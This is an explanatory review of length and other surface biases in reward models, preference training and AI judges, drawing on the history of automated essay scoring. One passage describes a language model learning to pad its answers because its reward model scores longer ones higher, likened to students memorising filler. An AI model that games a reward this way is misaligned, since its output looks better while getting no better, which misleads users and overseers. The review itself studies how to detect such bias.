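# Construct-irrelevant features in learned judgments of response quality

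## What construct-irrelevant variance is, and how learned judges score responses

In educational testing, construct-irrelevant variance is stable differences between scores that come from something other than the quality the test is meant to measure. An essay test has it if longer essays earn higher marks regardless of merit. Many of the models that score the output of language models have the same problem. They learn what a good response looks like from human or machine judgments, and they can also learn to favor length, lists, bold type, a confident tone or flattery. A reader can spot these surface features without judging the content. Developers use the scores to train chatbots, choose among candidate answers and rank systems, so the same preferences can end up in the products.

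*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether five language models, acting as judges, favored padded answers. It used 50 pairs of equally correct answers on topics from mathematics to creative writing. The short answers averaged about 64 words and the padded ones about 178, with more elaboration but no new facts, so a fair verdict was a tie. Each judge's score was its share of verdicts for the longer answer minus its share for the shorter one, so an even-handed judge would score zero. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40. (Without any ties, +0.44 would mean choosing the padded answer 72 times in 100.) GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, but with only 50 pairs neither score is clearly different from zero. In 25 further pairs, the short answer was a truncated copy of a complete one, and every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Llama and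 Gemini therefore rewarded padding even though they could recognize completeness.

Those models date from early 2025, and newer results leave it unclear how common the problem is. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the share fell to 57%. By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026, on a standard set of chatbot answers. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Neither figure isolates length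 bias, which means a higher score for a longer response where the extra length adds nothing of value, because a longer summary can also contain more information. But the difference between the two studies is a good reason not to assume that a judge will perform on one task as it did on another.

### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, set out the vocabulary that testing specialists use to discuss construct-irrelevant variance. A construct is the quality that a score is supposed to measure, such as writing ability, knowledge of chemistry or the helpfulness of a response. Nobody can observe a construct directly, and Messick treats any score as one of many possible indicators of it. He uses "score" broadly to include ratings, portfolios and judgments of artistic products, and applies it to objects as well as people, so the number a model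 assigns to a chatbot's answer also counts as a score.

Messick names two major threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when an assessment is too broad, and its scores contain "excess reliable variance" associated with other constructs or with the method of measurement. He thinks both are at work in every assessment.

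The word "reliable" is central to the definition because it excludes random error. A rater who loses concentration halfway through a pile of essays adds noise, most of which can be removed by averaging several ratings. If a rater adds a point for every extra page, averaging over more essays, or over more raters with the same habit, does not remove the bias. This second kind of error is worse for training a language model on the scores, because a stable preference pushes the model in the same direction thousands of times, while random errors push it in no particular direction.

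Messick divides irrelevant variance by its direction. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low for some people, as when a science test requires so much reading that poor readers cannot show what they know. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as when the format of a question gives away the answer, or when a musician has already practised the piece used in a sight-reading test.

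Both directions occur in reward models, which are trained on comparisons of responses to give each response a single number. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school maths problems and checked which one a reward model scored higher. They then had a language model lengthen the correct solutions from an average of about 171 words to 477, while the incorrect ones stayed at about 184.

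- An older reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time in its concise form and 83.7% of the time in its padded form. Padding made the item irrelevantly easy.
- AllenAI-Llama-8B, a much stronger and newer model, fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Here padding was an irrelevant difficulty. Its developers had curated the training data against a preference for long answers, and they seem to have overshot.

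The DeBERTa result also illustrates the other threat. When responses were similar in length, the model did no better than chance, so its score reflected almost nothing about mathematical correctness and depended on length instead. On a benchmark where correct answers happened to be longer, the same model would have looked quite competent.

For Messick, whether DeBERTa's score is valid would depend on its purpose, because validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the instrument itself. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) concludes that each inference and each use needs its own evidence. Messick's own example is a test of subject knowledge that requires a lot of reading. If the test is used only to predict performance in a job that also requires reading, the reading demand is relevant. Similarly, if annotators like long answers, a reward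 model score that includes length may be a good predictor of which answer they will choose but a poor measure of which answer is more correct. A claim that a reward model is valid must therefore specify how its score is to be interpreted, and, as Messick warned, people can reasonably disagree about which features are irrelevant under that interpretation.

### How the scores come about

A learned judge is any model trained or prompted to score or rank responses. Essay-scoring engines are an older type. For language models, scoring mostly takes one of three forms, and a preference for surface features is found in a different part of each.

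**Reward models.** *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe for training on preferences. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses receive high reward. The reward model is usually also a language model, with an extra layer on top that outputs one number.

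What ties that number to the preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two responses A and B,

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.50, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training minimizes the average of

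−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

over all the comparisons, which raises the reward of responses that people chose relative to those they turned down. Only differences count. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and comparing rewards across prompts is risky.

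The formula also doesn't represent why annotators prefer a response. If they choose the padded one of two equally good answers 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward for the padding is one point, which is indistinguishable from a point for accuracy. That point then affects results wherever the reward model is used. Besides reinforcement learning, Fein and colleagues list best-of-N sampling (generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward), filtering of training data and automated searches for harmful output.

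**Preference losses.** A preference loss skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The best-known one is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the reinforcement-learning step itself. That step maximizes reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, normally a copy of the policy from before preference training. For any reward r, the best policy under this objective is proportional to

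π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

so it takes the reference model's probability for each response y and scales it up or down according to the reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt the last term cancels. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula produces the DPO loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

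−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

The implied reward, β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. With β at 0.1, a preferred response that is now 148 times as likely as before has an implied reward of 0.5. If the rejected response has become 148 times less likely, its implied reward is −0.5, and the gap of one point again predicts a preference of 0.73. Each training step gives more weight to pairs that the implied reward still puts in the wrong order.

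Developers use DPO because it is simpler than reinforcement learning and needs no new responses from the policy during training. But DPO has no separate scorer that anyone could inspect before the policy learns from it. If padded responses tend to be preferred in the data, training directly raises the probability that the model writes them.

**AI judges.** An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with a question, one or two responses and usually some criteria. It returns a score or a verdict. Soumik asked for "A", "B" or "tie" with reasons, and in one variant also for marks from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. No formula links these verdicts to a set of human comparisons. The judge's standard of quality comes from its earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

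Companies use AI judges in production to check the output of their own systems, and researchers use them to rank models on benchmarks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) note in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that an AI judge's choice between two responses also often becomes the training signal for reinforcement learning or DPO. The judge's habits then replace the annotators' habits in the formulas above.

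### Why agreement cannot show validity

People tend to evaluate a judge by checking agreement. They run it twice, compare it with a second judge, or compare it with human labels. The first two checks measure reliability, which is how consistent scores are when someone repeats the measurement or changes the rater. According to the National Research Council, reliability establishes that a test measures something with some consistency, while validity concerns what it measures.

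Two raters' scores can correlate more strongly with each other than with the construct they are meant to measure. If each rater's scores have a variance of 1.00, this could be made up of three independent parts: 0.50 from the construct, 0.25 from length and 0.25 from random error. If the two raters share the construct and length parts but make separate random errors, their scores correlate at 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. Each rater's scores correlate with the construct at only 0.50 / √(1.00 × 0.50), or 0.71.

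Now average over more raters with the same habit. The random part shrinks and the length part stays.

| Scores | Agreement between two such sets | Share of variance from length | Correlation with the construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.75 | 25% | 0.71 |
| Average of 10 raters | 0.97 | 32% | 0.80 |
| No random error left | 1.00 | 33% | 0.82 |

Averaging raises the correlation with the construct from 0.71 to at most 0.82. At that limit, agreement is perfect, but a third of the variance is still construct-irrelevant.

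A second group of raters has no length habit but makes twice as much random error, so the construct and the error each contribute 0.50 of the variance. Two of these raters agree at only 0.50. Yet each one's scores correlate with the construct at 0.71, the same as in the first group, and the average of ten raters' scores correlates with it at 0.95. Selecting raters by agreement would therefore pick the wrong group, so agreement alone cannot show validity. In real data, length and quality are usually somewhat correlated, so the variance does not split this cleanly, but the argument does not require it to.

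A reliability coefficient can overstate how much of the variance in scores comes from quality. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a value of 0.7 as 70% of variance reflecting true quality differences and 30% measurement error. That holds only if nothing stable besides quality affects the scores. In classical test theory, a "true score" is the average over endless repetitions of the same measurement, so it includes any steady bonus for length. The first pair of raters above has a reliability of 0.75, but quality accounts for only 50% of the variance.

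Hossain and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with reference labels and found that the judges' mistakes tended to coincide. For ten judges built from open-weight models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. The ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges under a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the reference labels could explain some of this correlation, since they would make every accurate judge appear wrong on the same items. The study also does not trace the shared errors to length or any other feature. Even so, the correlations make a panel's unanimous verdict much weaker evidence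 than it appears.

Consistency across repeated runs of the same judge is even weaker evidence of validity, because a judge that always chose the first response would have perfect test-retest reliability and no validity. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 as judges but favoured one position in the prompt, departing from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

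Agreement with people is better evidence, because people may not share the AI judges' biases. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three AI judges agreed with one another far more than the three human annotators did, and the researchers concluded that the judges were following a shared model pattern rather than human judgment. Without the human scores, the judges' agreement would have looked reassuring. But human labels can reveal a bias only to the extent that the annotators don't share it, and human essay raters also respond to length. Cohen's kappa does not solve this problem, because it discounts only the matches two raters would produce by chance. On the chatbot answers that Norman and colleagues used, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human labels, with a kappa of 0.51, which still includes any agreement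 due to a shared bias.

Evidence of validity requires a test that separates the parts of the score, such as an edit that changes a response's length but not its quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, add the requirement that the verdict change when a small edit changes the construct. A judge that answered "tie" to everything would pass the first test but fail the second.

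## What essay scoring found about length

Testing specialists ran into this problem as soon as they tried to have computers mark essays. Project Essay Grade, which the American psychologist Ellis Page introduced in 1966, could not follow an argument, so it relied on countable features. Page called the qualities that matter in an essay, such as fluency and diction, "trins" (short for intrinsic), and the countable features that tend to accompany them "proxes" (short for approximations). Education Week (1995), reporting on a later version of the program, used length as an example of a prox, because raters tend to give longer essays higher scores.

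The method was multiple regression. People rated a set of essays, the computer measured the proxes in each one, and the researchers looked for the weights b that brought

score = b₀ + b₁ · prox₁ + b₂ · prox₂ + …

as close as possible to the human ratings. The program then applied those weights to new essays. For the 1995 version, a testing company supplied 1,314 essays with at least two human ratings each, and the researchers used 1,014 of them to tune the program.

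This procedure cannot distinguish a prox that is part of good writing from one that merely correlates with it. If length predicts the ratings, it receives a weight, just as padding earns reward when annotators prefer it. But the method did succeed in imitating human scoring. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, credit Page with showing in 1966 that nobody could tell the program's ratings from those of human raters. How much the program relied on length therefore depended partly on the raters.

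### How closely human scores follow length

*Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) reviewed the research on length and quality for Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the GRE and TOEFL, and suggested ways to study whether length threatens the validity of essay tests. The largest study of the period came from the College Board, which owns the SAT. *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, by Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, analyzed 2,820 essays from the first three sittings of the SAT's new writing section in 2005. Students had 25 minutes to respond to a general question. Two trained raters each scored the essay from 1 to 6, for a total of 2 to 12, and temporary staff counted the words.

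Word count and score correlated at 0.62, close to the average in earlier studies, and word count explained 39% of the variance in scores. Essays averaged 290 words, with a standard deviation of about 82. Based on those figures, an extra 100 words was associated with a score about 1.3 points higher. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.68 for each of the six essay questions, and between 0.59 and 0.65 for every gender, ethnic and language group.

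Kobrin and colleagues found that, after accounting for word count, other surface features explained little more of the variance in scores. The number of paragraphs added 0.1 percentage points to the variance explained, use of the first person added 1.1, and reaching the second page of the answer sheet added about 1.5. Among essays with the same word count, those that reached the second page averaged 7.2 points and those that did not averaged 6.5. Large handwriting fills more paper with the same number of words, so the raters may have responded to how long an essay looked. However, the word counts were rough. When two people counted the same essay, they came within two words of each other only 77% of the time, so some of the score difference could be due to length that the counts missed.

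The College Board was responding to Les Perelman, a writing teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had told a reporter that anyone who graded SAT essays by length, without reading them, would be right more than 90% of the time. Kobrin and colleagues point out that he had looked at only a limited number of essays, which the College Board used to train raters, and that the correlation between length and score was much lower than he had suggested. They also found a 220-word essay that earned 11 points and a 329-word essay that earned 12, and argue that developing a point of view takes a certain amount of space.

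The two exceptions are weak evidence, because a correlation of 0.62 allows many exceptions. The argument about space is more serious, but a correlation can't show whether raters reward length itself or the fuller reasoning that tends to take more words. Kobrin and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment with essays that use the same examples and differ only in length.

### The association depends on the task

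In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman later gathered results from College Board reports, another researcher's data and his own assessments at MIT, and compared them by how long the students had to write.

| Writing conditions | Share of score variance that length explains |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% |
| One hour | About 20% |
| 72 hours | 10% or less |
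| No time limit, but a limit of 1,250 words (psychology course essays) | 1.7% |

When a student has 25 minutes to write on an unfamiliar topic, the word count reflects how readily they can produce ideas and sentences, so a rater who follows it will often be right. Nearly everyone can fill the space if they have three days, so word count is then little indication of the writer's ability. Perelman observes that longer papers within an assigned range are usually no better than shorter ones. A scorer trained on 25-minute essays will therefore weight length in a way that doesn't suit take-home papers, even if it imitates the original raters perfectly.

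Perelman's comparison has a weakness, which is that time was not the only thing that varied. The figures come from different students, raters and topics. Longer assignments also tend to specify a length and to allow students to prepare, as he acknowledges, and a specified length lowers the correlation all by itself. Suppose that length and score correlate at r = 0.62, as they did on the SAT. A word limit then halves the spread of lengths, while raters go on giving the same credit per word. The correlation becomes

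u · r / √(1 − r² + u² · r²),

where u is the new spread as a fraction of the old one. With u = 0.5 the result is 0.37, and length explains 14% of the variance instead of 38%. The raters have not changed at all. A low correlation in a set of responses of similar length is therefore poor evidence that a judge ignores length.

### How length got back into e-rater

ETS began using its own scoring program, e-rater, in 1999. Its developers knew that length would predict human scores well, but they removed every direct measure of it because the guide that human raters follow does not list length as a criterion (Burstein and Chodorow, *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*).

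Length still affected e-rater's scores through other features. For each essay topic, e-rater measured about 52 features in 270 essays that people had scored, and a regression procedure kept the 8 to 12 that best predicted those scores. Many of the features were raw counts. Two of the five that the procedure chose most often were the number of words like "would" and "might" and the number of terms that develop an argument. If a student writes twice as much in the same style, both counts roughly double.

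Another of the five compared the vocabulary of each separate argument in an essay with the vocabulary of essays at each score level, and gave each argument a score from 1 to 6. For an essay with n arguments, the program combined these scores as

(sum of the argument scores + n) / (n + 1)

and rounded to the nearest whole number. Burstein and Chodorow present this as a modest adjustment for the number of arguments. Take an essay in which every argument scores 4. With two arguments the result is (8 + 2) / 3 = 3.33, which rounds to 3. With ten arguments it is (40 + 10) / 11 = 4.55, which rounds to 5. The vocabulary is equally good in both essays.

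ETS researchers Chodorow and Burstein later checked how much of e-rater's success came from length. *Beyond Essay Length* (2004) used essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The 1999 version of e-rater explained little of the variance in human scores beyond what length alone could predict. A 2001 version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of the vocabulary. The developers reduced the problem by measuring more of what makes an essay good, after leaving out the word count had achieved little.

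Version 2, which Attali and Burstein describe, replaced the dozens of features with ten, most of them designed to be independent of length. For example, it divides the number of errors by the number of words. Length still affects these error rates, however. Many essays contain no errors of a given type, which makes the rates awkward to handle statistically, so the program adds one to every error count before dividing. A flawless essay of 150 words then has a rate of 1/150, or 0.0067, while a flawless essay of 450 words has a rate of 1/450, or 0.0022. Attali and Burstein mention this effect. It rewards length, but it is defensible, since 450 correct words are better evidence of accuracy than 150.

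A much larger bonus came from the two features with the highest weights, which ETS named "organization" and "development". Both depend on dividing an essay into discourse elements, such as the thesis, the main ideas, the supporting ideas and the conclusion. In Perelman's account, organization is the number of elements (n) and development is their average length in words. If W is the total number of words, then

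organization × development = n × (W / n) = W.

Eight elements with an average of 40 words make an essay of 320 words, and four such elements make an essay of 160. E-rater adds its features up instead of multiplying them, but logarithms turn a product into a sum. With weights a and b,

a · log n + b · log(W / n) = b · log W + (a − b) · log n.

If the weights are equal, this rewards only the logarithm of the word count. If organization has the larger weight, students also gain by spreading the same words over more elements.

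The real program departs from this identity only for essays that go beyond a fixed template. Attali and Burstein measured organization against an introduction, three main points that each have a supporting idea, and a conclusion, so a fourth main point earned nothing. In longer essays, a student could still raise the development score by making each element wordier. The difference seems to have been small in practice. Perelman cites a 2008 study in which two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, found both features so strongly correlated with word count that they could replace both with word count. Organization and development together carried more than two-fifths of the total weight on average across the ten testing programs in Attali and Burstein's data.

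### The dispute over what e-rater measures

Attali and Burstein did not think agreement with human raters was enough to defend a scoring program. They noted that a program that considers only length can agree with raters almost as well as raters agree with each other, and wrote, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." Burstein and Chodorow report that e-rater came within one point of a human rater about 92% of the time, the same as a second human rater. But giving every essay a 4 would come within one point about 83% of the time, because most essays fall in the middle of the six-point scale.

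Perelman used the concession about length to argue against automated essay scoring as a whole. He claimed that scores from programs like e-rater depend largely on length, that they look accurate because the essays are short and timed, and that the features the programs measure have little to do with good writing. A program that scores vocabulary by word length and rarity will rate "plethora" above "many", which most writing guides would call a fault. He alleged both of Messick's threats to validity: that the score includes length, and that it leaves out meaning, audience and reasoning. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, makes a related objection to a well-publicized 2012 study that found automated scoring as accurate as human scoring. The study never defined the writing ability that the scores were supposed to measure, and half of its "essays" were one-paragraph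 responses.

The best evidence on ETS's side came before Perelman's chapter. Attali and Burstein found almost 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12 who had each written two essays on different topics. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated at 0.59. The average of two human raters did about as well, at 0.58. The researchers then compared e-rater's score on one essay with the human score on the other, and estimated what the correlation would be without random error:

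corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(0.59 × 0.58).

The answer was 0.97, which implies an observed correlation of about 0.57. They concluded that e-rater and human raters measure virtually the same construct.

This is better evidence than agreement on a single essay, because a lucky match on one topic would not carry over to another. But the correction removes only random error. If some students regularly write more than others, and both e-rater and the raters give credit for length, that shared credit also pushes the correlation toward 1. Perelman could accept the 0.97 and still object, because his complaint covered timed essays "be they graded by humans or machines".

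At ETS, Attali and Burstein also wanted experts to be able to set the feature weights. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which people tried to trick the program, and reports that later versions flag suspicious essays. These measures limit what a test-taker can gain from length, but they don't show how much length contributes to an ordinary score.

### Memorized filler

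Students who believe that longer essays score higher can memorize filler in advance. Testing specialists use the term shell language for generic text that would fit almost any topic, such as "There are several compelling reasons to accept this claim, and each of them deserves careful examination." A student who memorizes a dozen such sentences can add a couple of hundred words without having anything to say about the question. This is construct-irrelevant easiness that the test-taker creates on purpose. A language model that learns to pad its answers because its reward model gives longer ones higher scores uses much the same strategy.

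Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, examined whether using shell language raises essay scores. They ran a program that detects shell language on more than 200,000 essays from the GRE, the admission test for American graduate schools, and had two scoring experts check that its results matched their own judgment of what counts as shell language. They then used the program to choose essays for rescoring. If shell language had impressed the original raters, the essays with the most of it should have lost the most points when rescored.

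Bejar and colleagues found no such effect. The new scores were lower than the originals, but the researchers attribute this to general leniency in the original scoring, not to shell language. Raters whose scores correlate with length, as described above, may therefore still give no credit for obvious filler.

### Neural networks

Around 2016, researchers began to replace hand-picked features with neural networks that learn their own, so developers could no longer decide whether to include length. Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, tested how much a simple network improved when they gave it access to length.

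They measured this with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the standard agreement statistic for essay scores. Each disagreement between two raters has a cost equal to the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement costs four times as much as a one-point disagreement. QWK is

1 − (actual cost / cost expected by chance),

where chance means that each rater gives out the same mix of scores as before, but with no connection between the two. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0.

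The network produced a list of numbers for every word in an essay and averaged these lists, dividing their sum S by the essay's length L. Averaging removes most of the information about length. Jeon and Strube changed only the divisor, from the essay's own length to the average length for that topic, L_avg. Since

S / L_avg = (S / L) × (L / L_avg),

the network now received the same average as before, scaled up for long essays and down for short ones.

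On ASAP, a standard collection of school essays in which length and score correlate at 0.70, this raised the average QWK from 0.736 to 0.766, slightly above the 0.764 that more elaborate neural systems had reached. On TOEFL essays, where the correlation is 0.59, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 64.0%. Jeon and Strube take these results as a sign that earlier neural systems may have owed some of their success to length.

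The case looks weaker when the results are split by topic. Of the eight topics in ASAP, one showed a gain of 0.17, and the other seven gained an average of about 0.01. The topic with the large gain is the only one where length and score do not correlate strongly, so a simple reward for length cannot explain that gain. Adding length to a second model, built on the pretrained language model XLNet, raised its result only from 0.766 to 0.767. XLNet may already have picked up essay length from the text, or length may not have been useful for the task.

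### Results from 2026

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, used 18 open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, to score 1,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The essays came from the newer ASAP 2.0 collection, and human raters had already scored them from 1 to 6. The researchers gave the models the scoring guide but no scored examples.

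None of the 18 AI models reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.70, the usual minimum for operational use. The best reached 0.604, while human raters agree with each other at 0.745. The models' scores also followed length much less closely than human scores did. Human scores correlated with length at 0.73, while the median correlation for the models was 0.42 and the highest was 0.51. As a result, a typical model gave the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points more than the human raters did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points less.

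This result is the reverse of the padding problem that Soumik found in Llama and Gemini, and it shows that AI judges don't always score long responses higher than people do. The models may still have a length bias, since a model could undervalue long, well-developed essays and still overvalue padding.

Another fault of the models was that 97% of their scores were 2, 3 or 4, so Rangel and Davalos tried calibration. They used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each score level should begin on a model's scale, then applied those boundaries to the remaining essays. They repeated this with 40 random choices of the 100 essays, and did the same for a scorer that saw only the logarithm of the word count.

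| Scorer | Average QWK on the remaining essays |
|---|---|
| Best AI model, without calibration | 0.575 |
| Best AI model, calibrated | 0.538 |
| Average of the three best models, calibrated | 0.621 |
| Length alone, calibrated | 0.688 |
| Three best models plus length, calibrated | 0.758 |

Counting words therefore beat every open-weight model, and adding the word count to three of them brought agreement up to the human level. One of the formulas that the procedure produced shows what the word count was doing:

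s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average score from the three models) + 1.39 × ln(number of words).

An essay receives a 3 if s is between 2.52 and 3.43, and a 4 if it is between 3.43 and 4.08. Rangel and Davalos give the example of a 610-word essay that all three models scored 3. Its s is 3.68, so it receives a 4 (the human raters had given it a 5). If the essay had half as many words and the models still gave it a 3, s would fall by 1.39 × ln 2, or 0.96, and the essay would receive a 3. Doubling the number of words raises s by the same 0.96, while an extra point from all three models raises it by only 0.57.

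Whether that is an improvement depends on why the human scores follow length. Human raters may have given too much credit for length, in which case the formula reproduces their mistake and its QWK rises as a result. Or the longer essays may have been better in ways that the AI scores didn't reflect. The AI scores did contain information that length did not, since their median correlation with human scores was still 0.36 after controlling for length. But length also correlated with human scores at 0.64 after controlling for the typical AI score, and the data don't show how much of that correlation reflects quality.

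Rangel and Davalos see the length-only scorer as a check on validity and advise against using length to score essays when the decision matters. Yet they also advise schools to fit the formula that includes length to a few dozen locally scored essays, which is hard to reconcile with that warning. The formula can also do poorly on a new topic. When they fitted it on six topics and tested it on the seventh, the average QWK was 0.74, but it was 0.63 on essays about car-free cities, which were the longest in the sample. The best AI model without calibration scored 0.70 on those essays. As in Perelman's comparison, the right weight for length varied by task.

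The strongest proprietary models may make the formula unnecessary. Without calibration, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about as high as the agreement between human raters. But Rangel and Davalos ran these models on only 50 essays, and the 95% interval for Fable runs from 0.59 to 0.85 and overlaps the intervals of the best open-weight models on the same essays. They also report the correlation with length only for the open-weight models, so the proprietary models might agree with the raters because they judge the writing better or because they give credit for length as the raters do.

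An experiment that adds words without adding content avoids this ambiguity. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes one, using an automated scorer for a test of personal and professional skills in which students explain how they would handle a difficult situation. Language models from the GPT-5 family check each response for specific behavior, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression turns the results into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered each of 545 responses and had the system score it again.

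Pasting a second copy of the response after the first lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. The same change had raised the scores from an earlier scorer, also built on a neural language model, by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made responses 77% longer and left the average score essentially unchanged.

The responses were short, averaging 54 words, and a scorer that looks for particular behavior should be less sensitive to length than one that gives an overall impression. Still, one kind of filler raised the average score slightly, to 3.28. It was a stock sentence in which the student promises to handle the situation respectfully, without confrontation or judgment. A student could memorize such a sentence for any scenario, but it also describes behavior that the test is meant to reward, so the increase is not clearly a mistake.

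## Deciding whether a feature is irrelevant

Whether the scorer was wrong to reward that stock sentence depends on what the test should measure, and the same is true of length. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, give two possible explanations for a correlation between length and scores. Length may be a fair cue (they call it an "appropriate heuristic"), because developing a point takes words, so longer essays tend to contain more of what raters are looking for. Or the correlation may reflect a judgment bias, in which raters give credit for words that add nothing. As with the SAT essays, the correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

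Developers have to decide whether a feature is irrelevant before they can measure or correct a bias toward it. If they mistake a fair cue for a bias, they will train a judge to ignore real content, and if they make the opposite mistake, they will reward padding.

Messick uses a mathematics test to show that whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. Suppose a student solves a problem but explains the solution badly. If the test measures mathematical knowledge, the bad explanation should not lower the score, because communication skill is irrelevant to that construct. But the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics sets standards for a broader construct, mathematical power, which includes both knowledge and communication. On a test of mathematical power, the same explanation should lower the score. In Messick's view, the decision depends on how strong the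 evidence and arguments are for counting the feature as part of the construct.

Walsh and Ivan treated spelling and grammar as irrelevant in their test of personal and professional skills, then checked whether their scorer did the same. When they corrupted 30% of the characters in each response at random, the text was barely legible, but the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. That small drop is a success on their test, but it would be a serious fault in a scorer for a language test, where spelling and grammar count.

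### Testing the two readings on essays

Powers recommended two kinds of study for deciding whether length is relevant. A correlational study checks whether length still predicts scores after accounting for other things known about the writers. It is most useful for ruling out an effect of length, since a feature unrelated to the scores is unlikely to influence them. An experiment varies length while holding quality fixed, which gives better evidence of whether length affects scores. Fleckenstein and colleagues carried out both kinds of study.

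Their correlational study drew on 2,722 eleventh-grade students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to write an essay in English on whether relating well to students matters more in a teacher than knowing the subject. Two trained raters at ETS scored each essay from 0 to 5. The researchers also estimated each student's English proficiency from a school grade, reading and listening tests, and the student's own opinion of their writing. If length were only a sign of proficiency, it should correlate strongly with proficiency and add little to a prediction of the essay's score that already included proficiency.

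The correlation between length and proficiency was only 0.36. Proficiency and background variables such as gender and country explained 38% of the variance in scores, and adding word count raised this to 62%. Fleckenstein and colleagues say that the additional 24 percentage points could support the bias interpretation, but acknowledge that their measure of proficiency was incomplete.

The incompleteness matters because ETS told its raters to reward organization and specific examples, which a student with excellent English can neglect. The 24 points therefore include any merit that makes an essay longer and that general ability in English does not predict. Length was more than a stand-in for proficiency, but the raters may still have been right to reward it.

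For the experiment, the researchers recruited 84 trainee teachers and selected 45 of the essays, five for each combination of three quality levels (scores of 2, 3 and 4, where both ETS raters had agreed) and three lengths (up to 261 words, 262 to 318, and 319 or more). Each trainee used the ETS scoring guide to mark one essay from each of the nine combinations. Because this design made quality and length unrelated, any effect of length on the marks should be a bias.

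| ETS score | Trainees' average mark, short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The trainees marked longer essays down, mainly the weakest ones. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that many language teachers think good writing means avoiding mistakes, and a longer text usually contains more of them.

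But the quality levels came from ETS raters, who may themselves favor length. If they add half a point to long essays and take half a point off short ones, a short essay with a score of 2 deserves 2.5 and a long one deserves 1.5. Trainees with no length bias would give those marks, which are close to the actual averages of 2.33 and 1.49. A constant bonus cannot be the full explanation, because it would also produce a one-point gap at the higher levels, where the actual gap was 0.19. The experiment therefore can't show whether the trainees undervalued length or the experts overvalued it.

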